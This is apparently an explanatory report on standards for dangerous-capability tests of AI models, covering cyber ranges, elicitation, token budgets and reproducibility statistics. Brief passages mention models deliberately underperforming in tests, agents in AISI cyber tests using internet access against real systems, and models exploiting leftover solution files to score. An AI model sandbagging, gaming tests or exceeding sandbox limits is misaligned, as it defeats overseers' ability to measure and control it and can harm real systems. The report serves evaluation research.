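# Reproducibility and worst-case elicitation in standards for testing dangerous AI capabilities

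## What dangerous-capability tests are and why they need standards

A dangerous-capability test measures whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as a serious cyberattack. AI companies run these tests on their own models, usually before release, and several governments have set up institutes that run them too. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assesses models for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities that could be used for both peaceful and hostile ends, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026).

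In many tests, the model works alone on a task and software grades the result. In a human uplift study, people attempt a task with the model's help, and testers compare their results with those of people who have only ordinary resources, such as internet search.

A model may have an ability but not show it, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests and add filters that block them. These safeguards can fail, and people can sometimes remove them, so testers who want to know what a model could do often switch the safeguards off first.

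### A cyber test, step by step

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has built some of the best-documented tests of hacking ability. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. One is a suite of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, a format from security competitions. The testers hide a short string of text, the flag, in a computer system with a weakness, and the model must exploit the weakness to read it. The other, The Last Ones, is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model must attack from beginning to end. The network represents a small, weakly defended company. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

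A language model on its own only produces text, so it cannot attack anything until someone connects it to tools through software called a scaffold. In AISI's tests, the scaffold gives the model a command line and the programming language Python. The model writes a command, and the scaffold runs it inside a sandbox (an isolated environment that keeps the model away from real systems) and returns the output. The model then uses the output to generate its next command. This loop can run for a very long time. When the record of the attempt grows too long for the model to process at once, the scaffold replaces the older part with a summary that the model wrote.

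If the model never succeeds, an attempt usually ends when the model uses up its token budget, the amount of text it may read and write on one task. A token is a word or a piece of a word. AISI allowed 50 million tokens for each attempt at a capture-the-flag task and 100 million for The Last Ones. These budgets allow less new work than their size suggests, because the model rereads the record of its own work at every step and all of that reading counts.

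Scoring is automatic. A capture-the-flag task is scored on whether the model produces the flag, and The Last Ones on the share of its 32 steps that the model completes. Each model made five attempts at each task. The scaffold told the model whether it had finished the task, but not how close it was.

Every detail in this description is a choice. Another laboratory could run the same 71 tasks with a tenth of the tokens, a single attempt or different tools, and would probably publish a different score for the same model.

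### Elicitation

Elicitation is what testers do to bring out a trained model's capabilities. They may rewrite the prompt, add tools, allow more computation or train the model further. Results on the range The Last Ones show how much a test's outcome can depend on elicitation. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model AISI tested finished the range on fewer than 30 million tokens. In April 2026 AISI announced that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, was the first to finish it. A laboratory that stopped the same model at 10 million tokens would have recorded a failure, even though the model was equally capable.

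Success in a test of this kind is strong evidence that the model has the ability. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, or the testers may have stopped too early or set the task up badly. AISI therefore treats a score that is still rising when the model reaches its token limit as a lower bound on what the model can do.

Worst-case elicitation is an attempt to find the most that anyone can make a model do, rather than how it typically performs. Some elicitation is meant to measure typical performance, which is what a company needs to know when choosing a model to answer customers' questions. Someone assessing the risk of a cyberattack needs to know the worst case, because an attacker can try many approaches and use the one that works.

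Tests that skip this work can mislead even when the testers run them carefully. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, give the example of Meta's Llama 3. Meta tested how readily the model complied with requests for harmful content. But anyone could download the model and remove its safeguards with cheap further training, which Meta's test did not account for. Readers could therefore learn from the result how Llama 3 behaved as Meta released it, but rather little about what a determined person could do with it.

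### What depends on the result

AI companies and governments use capability thresholds to attach consequences to these tests. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. By 2024, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each published a policy with such thresholds, under which test results help determine how closely the company must guard a model and whether it may release the model. In spring 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google and Meta, also committed to define the point at which a severe risk would be intolerable and to check whether their models had reached it.

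Those promises were voluntary, but the EU's AI Act now requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them. According to Paskov and colleagues, a bad result could plausibly lead the EU's AI Office to ask for more information, request safety measures, have the model taken off the market or, in extreme cases, impose a fine.

The United States has taken a different approach. A June 2026 executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, addresses advanced models and their cyber capabilities. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that the order sets up a classified benchmarking process to determine how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes the designation. The order also provides for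 a voluntary framework for developers. As of October, the administration had not released that framework to the public, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) lists which models it covers as an unanswered question.

AI models have already shown the abilities at issue. On December 1, 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range to date, which has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models solved the range in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get from them.

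### What a standard is for

A technical standard is a written specification that lets different people do the same thing in the same way. Dangerous-capability tests would benefit from one because small differences in method change the results. Paskov and colleagues point out that question phrasing and test structure can each shift a model's score substantially. They also cite a case in which one set of science questions gave noisy results over ten runs with no change in method. Without an agreed procedure, if two laboratories report different scores for two models, a reader cannot tell whether the models differ or only the tests do.

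Standards also let outsiders check a result. Under the AI Act, the developer, the AI Office and independent experts working for it may all test the same model. Suppose the developer reports that its model cannot break into a network, and the AI Office finds that it can. To resolve the disagreement, someone has to know exactly what each of them did and, ideally, be able to rerun both tests.

Regulators need rules they can enforce. In European law, harmonised standards help by translating legal requirements into technical specifications. Once the European Commission has listed such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a product that complies with it has a "presumption of conformity". The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proof from the company to the authorities, who must show that the product breaks the law. If a harmonised standard contained a weak test,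 a developer whose model passed it would still benefit from that presumption.

In this field, "standard" can mean three things. A standard for running a test fixes the procedure, which for The Last Ones would include the tools, the limit of 100 million tokens and the five attempts. A reporting standard leaves the procedure open but specifies what the laboratory must disclose about it afterwards. McFadyen and colleagues argue for something like this when they ask evaluators to publish scores across a range of token budgets and state their other choices explicitly. A pass criterion sets the acceptable score. For example, it might require stronger safeguards before release if a model completes The Last Ones even once in five attempts.

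A standard can set a test procedure, a pass criterion or reporting rules without the others, though a pass criterion means little without a procedure. AISI has at different times tested models on its capture-the-flag tasks with limits of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens, and a rule that a model may solve no more than half the tasks would be far stricter under the larger limit. Reporting rules are easier to agree on because they let each laboratory keep its own methods, but they only reveal the differences between those methods and do not remove them.

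### Who is writing the standards

Several bodies were at work on such tests, or on standards for them, in 2026:

- NIST, the US standards agency, writes voluntary guidance, including a January 2026 draft on automated tests, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and an August draft of a general method for assessing AI systems, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026).
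- CAISI, a centre within NIST, wrote the January draft and tests models itself.
- AISI builds and runs tests for the British government, sometimes with CAISI, as in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a Chinese model.
- The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science joins nine countries and the EU, and has issued a *Best Practice* document for outside evaluators.
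- The European Commission requests harmonised standards under the AI Act and reviews them before they gain legal force.
- ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, writes worldwide standards on AI testing together with its sister body, the IEC.
- CEN, CENELEC and ETSI are the European standards bodies; CEN and CENELEC draft the AI Act's standards through a joint committee, JTC 21.

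Much of the work these bodies have finished is on other subjects. ISO and the IEC are producing a series of standards on AI testing, numbered 42119. In November 2025 they published an overview that explains how to apply an existing family of software-testing standards to AI systems (ISO, 2025). Another part, on verification and validation, reached a late draft (ISO, 2026).

The part closest to dangerous-capability testing covers red teaming, in which testers act as adversaries and probe a system for weaknesses. According to the German standards body, work on it began in April 2025 and is still listed as a project (DIN, *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*). The Serbian standards body describes the planned document as guidance on planning and carrying out red-teaming exercises for any technology (ISS, *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*). Singapore has proposed another part, on benchmarking and red teaming for generative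 AI (SmartCitiesWorld, *Singapore puts forward standard for testing GenAI systems*). ISO lists that part as under development, with a working-group draft.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted a quality management standard for the AI Act on July 12, 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system*, 2026). Such a standard covers how a company organises its work and contains no test of what a model can do. In October 2025, the two bodies had agreed on exceptional measures to have the main AI Act standards ready by the last quarter of 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). But those standards are for "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category separate from the general-purpose models that dangerous-capability tests mostly examine.

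ETSI's standard EN 304 223 comes a little closer. It requires security testing before release, including tests under adversarial conditions, according to *Europe’s New AI Security Standard*, a blog post by HackerOne, which sells such testing. The standard mainly addresses whether someone can attack or manipulate an AI system, rather than how well the system could attack something else.

For general-purpose models, the EU relies for now on a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Companies may sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). MLex's *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reported that the Commission has put off formal technical standards for these models to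 try the code first. None of the ISO and European documents above gives a laboratory a procedure for finding out how dangerous a model's abilities are.

The field is young and committees are slow, which explains part of the delay, but two goals of testing are also hard to combine. Paskov and colleagues want evaluations to be reproducible, so that the same code and conditions give consistent results. They also want strong elicitation, including further training of the model and attacks that exploit access to its internal workings. A procedure that any competent laboratory can follow must be written before the test begins. But strong elicitation depends on skilled people who change their approach as they learn how a particular model responds, and nobody can write all of that down in advance. It is therefore unclear whether a test can be repeatable and also search for the most a model can do.

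## What reproducibility means for a test of an AI model

Measurement scientists use different terms for agreement between results within one laboratory and across several. *Repeatability/Reproducibility*, a page from the French science university AgroParisTech, gives the usual definitions. Repeatability is the agreement between results that the same operators get with the same procedure, equipment and location over a short time. Reproducibility is the agreement between results from different places and operators. "Intermediate precision" falls between the two and applies when one laboratory keeps its procedure over a long period but may change its staff, equipment or calibration.

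AISI could measure the repeatability of its cyber range The Last Ones by running it twice in one week on the same model with the same scaffold. If CAISI then ran the range in the United States with its own staff and computers, comparing the results would show how reproducible they are. Under ISO 5725, the main international standard on the subject, the second laboratory must follow the same written procedure. The international vocabulary of metrology allows different procedures. The stricter definition is more useful for a test standard, since the standard is meant to supply the procedure.

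Scores can be reproducible without being comparable across models or dates. AISI's capture-the-flag scores might be reproducible under either of the token limits it has used, but comparing an old model's score under the smaller limit with a new model's score under the larger one would reveal little about progress. Leaked answers also make scores less comparable, because if a test's solutions end up in training data, later models will score higher without being more capable. NIST's AITE programme guards against this by testing models on data they have not seen before, starting with models that handle images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

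Test results can agree with one another and still be wrong. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2025) separates precision, the closeness of test results to one another, from trueness, the closeness of their average to an accepted reference value. If ten laboratories had each stopped Claude Mythos Preview too early on the range The Last Ones, they would all have agreed that it failed, although the model can finish the range. A chemist can check trueness by testing a sample of known composition. But nobody knows in advance the most that a new AI model can do, so testers of dangerous capabilities can measure precision far more easily than trueness.

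### How far two laboratories can differ

ISO 5725 measures the precision of a method through an experiment between laboratories. In the basic design, each laboratory makes several independent measurements of the same sample. The organisers treat every result as a sum of three parts: the overall average for the method, an offset that belongs to the laboratory, and a random error that changes from one measurement to the next. The spread of results inside each laboratory shows the size of the random error. The averages of the laboratories will also differ, and whatever the random error cannot account for comes from the offsets. Expressed as variances, which are squares of standard deviations, the parts add up:

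reproducibility variance = between-laboratory variance + repeatability variance

Suppose a laboratory gives a model 100 tasks and the model solves half of them. If each task is like an independent coin toss, the standard error of the score is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 100, which is 0.05, or 5 percentage points. Suppose also that scores vary between laboratories with a standard deviation of 8 points because the laboratories use different prompts and tools. The combined standard deviation is then the square root of 5² + 8², or about 9.4 points.

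ISO 5725 multiplies such a figure by about 2.8 to get a practical limit. Two results should differ by more than the limit only about one time in twenty. Two runs in one laboratory could therefore be 14 points apart without anything being wrong, and single runs in two laboratories could be 26 points apart. If one laboratory reported 45% for one model and another reported 65% for a second model, a reader could not conclude that the second model was better.

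Adding tasks reduces the total only slightly, because it does not change the difference between laboratories. With 400 tasks, the standard error falls from 5 points to 2.5, but the total falls only from 9.4 to about 8.4. To reduce the difference between their results, laboratories have to agree on more of the procedure.

The ISO experiment can't be applied to every AI test. According to a summary by ANSI, the American standards body, the basic method is for procedures that laboratories have already standardised and use regularly, and it assumes that results are approximately normally distributed. A fixed set of questions could meet those conditions. Five attempts at a cyber range probably wouldn't produce normally distributed results, because most of them might get stuck at the same step. A search in which experts change their approach from day to day is not a standardised procedure.

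### What the standard error describes

The 5 points in the example can mean two different things. In February 2026 NIST published AI 800-3, statistical guidance for AI tests. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces the guidance, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on the particular questions in a test, from "generalized accuracy", its performance on the wider population of similar questions.

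Suppose a model always solves the same 50 of the 100 tasks and never solves the others. Every run gives 50%, so the score has no random error for these 100 tasks. As an estimate of how the model would do on other tasks of the same kind, the score still has a standard error of 5 points, because a different selection of tasks might have been easier or harder. A second model that has an even chance on every task also averages 50%, but its score on the same 100 tasks varies by about 5 points from run to run. The usual formula gives a standard error of 5 points for both models. NIST therefore warns that this simple method overstates the uncertainty when the score is meant to describe only the fixed test.

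Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy are both useful in regulation. A rule that requires stronger safeguards once a model solves half of a named set of tasks depends on benchmark accuracy. Someone who wants to know how the model would perform against real companies' networks needs something closer to generalized accuracy, and also has to believe that the tasks resemble those networks. NIST analysed results from 22 models on three public question sets and found that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The statistical model NIST recommends also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. Models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about simple tables and the other about whether arguments are logically valid, but they were more consistent on individual table questions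 than on individual logic questions.

Inconsistency of this kind is common in agents, which are models that work through tasks with tools. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to another NIST draft, draws on more than 500 test runs of 14 models, with five runs per task. The same agent, given the same task under identical conditions, frequently succeeded in one run and failed in another. The researchers' main concern was whether businesses can rely on such agents. In a dangerous-capability test, a laboratory that makes only one attempt per task can miss an ability that would have shown up on the next attempt.

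### Why scores change

Some of the variation comes from the way language models produce text. A model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. In a task with hundreds of steps, a different choice early on can lead the model to a different part of the network, and two attempts may have little in common. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At zero the software always takes the most likely token, yet the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that outputs vary even then. One cause is that providers process many customers' requests in batches. Which requests share a batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and the resulting rounding differences are sometimes enough to change which token is chosen when two are almost equally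 likely.

Results also depend on which company runs the model. Several providers may offer the same model, and some store its numbers at lower precision to save memory, or limit how much text it can process at once. Bugs in the serving software can also weaken a model in ways that are hard to spot in an average score. The Network recommends starting with a small trial run and investigating if the results do not roughly match scores published by the developer or others. This is a sensible check for faults, but it makes an outside laboratory's result less independent than it looks, because a score far below the developer's prompts an investigation and a matching score does not.

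A developer can also change a hosted model without changing its name. In the terms of ISO 5725, the laboratories are then no longer measuring the same sample. If one laboratory tests in March and another in April, they may be unable to tell whether a difference in their results comes from the method or the model. When the developer has released a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), laboratories can all download the same file. But each must then host the model itself, and the Network singles out self-hosting as a particular risk for running a model in a degraded state.

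Prompts affect scores more than one might expect. The Princeton researchers found that agents often coped well with real technical failures, such as a connection timeout, but could fail when someone reworded an instruction without changing its meaning.

Software can grade a capture-the-flag task exactly. For long written answers, laboratories often use another language model as the grader, and its output can also vary. Answer keys contain mistakes, too. The Princeton researchers tested how well agents could predict their own success on a benchmark of customer-service tasks. When they removed the tasks with known grading errors, almost all the agents' prediction scores improved, because the faulty key had marked confident, correct answers as wrong.

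Two laboratories with identical records can publish different scores. Suppose a model has a one-in-five chance of solving a task on each attempt and makes five attempts per task. A laboratory that reports the average across attempts will publish a score of about 20%, while one that counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds will publish about 67%. The Network asks evaluators to state which rule they used and to choose it according to their purpose, with an average for typical performance or a worst-case figure for assessing risk.

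Random sampling mostly adds to the repeatability variance in the ISO formula, and running more attempts reduces its effect. Prompts, serving arrangements and graders mostly add to the between-laboratory variance, because each laboratory tends to keep its own choices from one run to the next. A written procedure can standardize those choices.

### Joint tests between institutes

The Network's members have run three joint testing exercises. In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot that tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, on whether it made up claims when answering questions about a supplied text, and on performance in several languages. In February 2025, Singapore led an exercise in which members tested two models with published weights in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Farsi. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts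 on topics such as privacy and violent crime, and had both people and a language model grade the answers. The strength of the models' safeguards and the reliability of the automated grader, judged against human review, both varied with the language and the type of harm.

A third exercise, also in 2025, dealt with agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led the work on cybersecurity. The institutes took tasks from public benchmarks and focused on problems in testing methods rather than on the models' capabilities.

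These exercises are useful preparation for an ISO-style precision experiment, but the institutes ran them to work out what the procedure should be. An ISO experiment starts from a settled procedure and measures how much laboratories still disagree when they all follow it. The 8 points in the example above are therefore a guess at a quantity that nobody has yet measured properly for dangerous-capability tests.

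### Procedure, score and finding

When people call a test of an AI model reproducible, they may mean that the procedure, the score or a single finding is reproducible.

A procedure is reproducible if another competent laboratory can carry out the same steps from the written description. A score is reproducible if the second laboratory also gets a score within a stated margin of the first. A laboratory can follow the procedure faithfully and still get a different score, for any of the reasons above.

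A finding is a particular thing the model did, such as taking control of the simulated company's network by a certain route. Another team can check a finding by replay, which means running the recorded success again. The simplest way is to run the model's recorded commands against a fresh copy of the network. If the attack works again, the route is real. This kind of replay does not require the model, so it remains possible even after the developer has changed or withdrawn the model.

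Replaying the commands does not show how readily the model would come up with them. To measure that, the team has to give the model the same starting point, prompt and tools, and count how often it succeeds. If success is rare, say one attempt in twenty, five new attempts will all fail about 77% of the time. So a second team that saw five failures would have no good reason to reject the original finding, provided the first team had kept a full record of its success.

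This matters most for open-ended testing. A group of specialists might spend three weeks on a model and try 200 approaches before one works. Another group with the same three weeks might try other things and find nothing, or find something else. Neither the search nor its score would be reproducible in the sense of ISO 5725, but the second group could probably check the successful approach in an afternoon. Similarly, mathematicians can check a proof without repeating the years of work it may have taken to find.

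If the specialists find no way to make the model complete the attack, they have no recorded success for others to rerun. An outsider can read their notes and judge whether they tried hard enough, or can conduct a new search, but replaying the failed attempts cannot confirm that the model lacks the ability.

Replay depends on good records. The Network advises evaluators to keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs and the test environment's responses, along with the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code and all settings. Someone also has to read the logs, because models sometimes score highly by exploiting a fault in the test, such as a solution file that the testers left in the environment, and a replay will reproduce that exploit as faithfully as a real attack. Where specialists worked alongside the model, the record must also show which ideas came from them,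 because otherwise a successful replay may prove only that the specialists knew how to break into the target network.

### Laboratories without a standard method

A laboratory can be accredited without using a standard method. Accreditation bodies assess testing and calibration laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for their competence. The standard allows a laboratory to use its own methods, other non-standard methods, and standard methods that it has modified or used outside their intended scope, provided it validates them.

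Validation means showing that a method is fit for its intended use, and it must be as extensive as that use requires. A laboratory can validate a method by testing samples whose properties it already knows, changing the conditions to see how robust the method is, comparing the results with those of another validated method, or taking part in comparisons with other laboratories. It must record how it validated the method and the results. If the laboratory develops a new method, it must plan the work and assign it to competent people with adequate resources. It may depart from a method only if it documents, justifies and authorises the departure and the customer accepts it.

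Expert testing of a dangerous capability could in principle meet these terms, because they cover the laboratory's competence and evidence as well as the steps it follows. Validation would be difficult, however, because testers seldom have a model to practise on whose maximum capability is known, and a method that changes during a test is hard to validate beforehand.

### The guidance so far

The most detailed American guidance on running these tests is still NIST AI 800-2, a draft that CAISI released in January 2026. NIST wrote it for technical staff at organisations that develop, use or test AI systems, and took comments until the end of March. It covers automated benchmarks for language models and agents, including how to choose an objective, run the test, and analyse and report the results. The Network's guidance was still citing the draft in July.

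According to the Princeton researchers, the draft gives four principles for designing a test: comparability, resemblance to real conditions, control of costs, and "performance optimization", which is NIST's term for elicitation. The researchers wanted NIST to add reliability as a fifth and to make repeated runs a basic requirement. They quote NIST's statement that "high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behavior". NIST treats the measurement of worst cases as an emerging practice. It describes automated benchmarks as particularly useful to organisations that are short of time, expertise or money, but accepts that they cannot meet every objective.

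The Network built on this draft. Its members reached a preliminary consensus on automated tests in San Diego in December 2025 (NIST, 2026). They completed their first best-practice document around the time of a July 2026 meeting in Seoul, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

The document's most useful idea for a standard is to separate how testers score a model's outputs from how they obtain them. Evaluators should always apply the same criteria, marking scheme and graders to every model, so that scoring is comparable. How strictly they fix the prompts and settings depends on their aim. They should hold both constant to learn whether a particular prompt suits one model better than another, but they may need to adapt both to each model to learn what it can do, because poor results with one prompt are little evidence of what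 the model could do with a better one.

The rule shows that a test need not be uniform in every part. Two laboratories could use different prompts on The Last Ones and still count the same 32 steps in the same way. Their scores would still not be fully comparable. If one laboratory spent a month improving its prompts and the other spent a day, the difference between their scores would reflect the extra work on prompts as well as the model's ability. The Network addresses this mainly through documentation. It says evaluators should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

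The Network also warns that automation can skew the choice of what to test toward abilities that software can easily score. It suggests using automated tests as a baseline or screening tool, alongside periodic human review.

The document does not cover much of what a dangerous-capability assessment involves. The Network excludes red teaming, assessments that need expert judgement, human uplift studies, and the interpretation of results. It also excludes tests of agents, although it considers many of its practices applicable to them. The guidance therefore applies mainly to multiple-choice questions and automatically graded written answers, and only partly to a cyber range such as The Last Ones. The Network may cover the excluded areas in future publications.

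NIST has started on one of them. On November 24, 2026, its AI centre, by then called CAISSI, released a draft on measuring uplift. The draft is open for comment until February 22, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

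## The most a model can do, and how far fixed tests fall short of it

A model's worst-case capability on a task is the highest success rate that anyone could get from it, using any elicitation method available within a stated budget. The budget covers everything an attacker might pay for, such as tokens, working hours, tools and further training. If M(B) is the set of available methods that cost no more than B, and p(m) is the model's success rate with method m, then

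worst-case capability at budget B = the maximum of p(m) over all m in M(B)

Testers try only some of the methods in M(B), so they may miss the best one. A failure is therefore weaker evidence than a success, because it shows only that the methods they tried did not work.

Any method that fits within a smaller budget also fits within a larger one, so worst-case capability never falls as B grows, but the score from a particular method can. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five cheap models up to four times the usual token allowance on 100 programming problems. Each model wrote three programs per problem and picked one to submit. On average, the models scored 8.6 percentage points lower than with a single attempt. In many cases the picking step returned no usable choice, which counted as a failure. When the researchers rescored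 the same programs and submitted the first available one in those cases, the loss became a gain of 3.6 points with no extra computation. A laboratory that used only the original rule might have concluded that extra computation made the models worse at programming.

Random variation can also inflate the best rate that testers find. Suppose testers try 20 methods five times each, and every method has a true success rate of 20%. There is about a 70% chance that at least one method will succeed three or more times, and the testers may report a best rate of 60% or higher. The model does have the ability, but the reported rate is at least triple the true rate. The testers can correct this by running the best method again and counting only the new attempts, but they still won't know how well untried methods would work.

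### The assumption behind "the model cannot do it"

When a developer reports that its model cannot carry out a cyberattack, the evidence is usually that testers tried to make it do so and failed. That failure supports the conclusion only if the testers would have succeeded with a capable model. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, call this the assumption of adequate capability elicitation in *Declare and Justify*, and argue that regulators should require developers to state it openly and justify it.

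Barnett and Thiergart list two further assumptions that a "cannot do" claim about an existing model needs. The testers must have thought of all the relevant ways the model could cause harm. The test tasks must also be necessary steps toward that harm, because otherwise a model could fail the test and still cause the harm by another route.

How hard it is to justify the elicitation assumption depends on the threat. If the worry is human misuse, testers need to get only as much out of the model as an attacker could. They may manage this because they have advantages the public lacks, such as a version of the model without safety training. If the worry is that a model might cause harm on its own initiative, testers have no human attacker to compare themselves with and must come close to the model's true limit. The assumption would also be false if a model deliberately underperformed during testing.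 Barnett and Thiergart do not think anyone currently knows how to justify the assumption for a model acting on its own.

In a companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) report that GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error, in the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. With a better scaffold built by another team, Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% in one attempt and all of them when it could try several times. GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model, but the case shows the effect of poor elicitation unusually clearly because the model did not change between the two results.

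Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to halt development if a developer cannot adequately justify its assumptions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that current tests are generally not enough to rule out a given harmful capability, and describes the worst behaviour found in an assessment as only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. If that is right, a regulator who applied Barnett and Thiergart's rule strictly would have to stop nearly all work on advanced models. Requiring developers to publish these assumptions would be much easier, and readers could at least see how much a negative result depends on them.

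Published research often omits necessary details about elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI models, argues that without a description of the elicitation, a claim about a model's capabilities is really a claim about a test configuration.

### Three meanings of "at most"

A sentence such as "the model can solve at most half of these tasks" can have three meanings:

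- **The testers' best** is the highest success rate that the testers actually obtained.
- **The reference attacker's best** is the highest rate that a particular kind of misuser could obtain. The reference attacker is a description of that misuser's skill, time and money, which the testers try to match.
- **The all-time best** is the highest rate that anyone could ever obtain, including with methods that nobody has invented yet.

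A requirement in a standard is useful only if a laboratory could either meet it or fail it. Every laboratory can report the best result its own testers got, even if they spent one afternoon on the model and used a poor prompt, so requiring that would have no effect. No laboratory can establish the best result anyone will ever get from the model. The people who first ran CyberSecEval 2 on GPT-4 Turbo, however diligent they were, could not have used a scaffold that did not yet exist.

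Of the three, only the reference attacker's best is something a standard can require, because a laboratory can fail to find it and can also produce evidence of having done enough. A laboratory can fail, for example, by stopping at 10 million tokens when the attacker could afford 50 million. As evidence that it has done enough, it can show that its staff had at least as much skill, time, money and access to the model as the attacker. This does not prove that the testers found the best method, but outsiders can examine the evidence and object to it.

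*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside review, already grades companies' safety policies partly on whether they give reasons to believe that their elicitation is comprehensive enough to match that of likely attackers. One developer scored 50% on this criterion because it had committed to intensive elicitation but had not shown that its methods were comprehensive enough. The developer acknowledged in its policy that others might put "significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities than we put into assessing risk", and called for conservatism to allow for this.

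Barnett and Thiergart expect testers to elicit more from a model than amateurs can, but not necessarily more than the intelligence service of a large state, whose abilities are secret. Testers also lose their advantages if someone steals the model or its developer publishes the weights.

Giving a model an attacker's tools can itself be dangerous. AISI gave AI agents internet access in a cyber test because a real attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs the agents used it to act against real systems. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and tightened its controls on internet access before resuming most of its testing. The controls seem clearly justified, but a test with restricted internet access may understate what an attacker could achieve, because the attacker's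 model would not face the same restrictions.

### Time horizons and AISI's token cap

AISI's tests provide the best measurements of how far a fixed procedure can fall short. Many of the results concern time horizons, which measure a model's ability by how long a human expert would need for the tasks the model can complete.

AISI assigns each capture-the-flag task in its "narrow cyber suite" a length, which is the time an expert would need to complete it. It timed people on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then fits a curve to the model's success rates, which tend to fall as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 80%. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

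AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that AISI chose the limit of 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time, even though it understates what the best models can do. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon for them.

Even with the limit of 2.5 million tokens, the suite is running out of hard tasks. When AISI published those results, only six tasks would have taken an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would have taken 12. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within the limit. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

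AISI uses time horizons to track the speed of progress. In November 2025 it estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. These figures all come from tests with the 2.5 million token limit, so a government using them to plan its defences would have been relying on the speed of progress under that limit.

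### What larger token budgets revealed

For years there was little reason to run longer tests. Older models tended to lose track of what they were doing or fail to recover from mistakes, so extra tokens mostly added to the cost of a failed attempt. AISI and the security company Irregular found that this had begun to change with models released around November 2025. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one step of the model's work. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, recent models could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than those in typical tests.

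In AISI's data, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each one adds about 5.4 points. If the pattern continued, the model would need nearly four more doublings, or about 650 million tokens per attempt, to reach 50%. A tester who saw the score rise by only a few points after doubling the budget might think the model was close to its limit, when each doubling was still adding as much as earlier ones had.

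The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. With the 50-million-token limit, an attempt cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. Irregular's attempts cost from under $1 to about $20 for most tasks, and close to $100 for some of the hardest. An attacker interested in one valuable target could easily pay for many such attempts.

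Irregular also proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high when the budget is too small for any attempt to succeed, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once the extra tokens mostly go to attempts that have already gone wrong. A criminal who wants the most break-ins for the money would stop near the lowest point. A spy who needs to enter one particular network may spend well past that point, so the budget with the lowest cost per success is not the same as the worst case.

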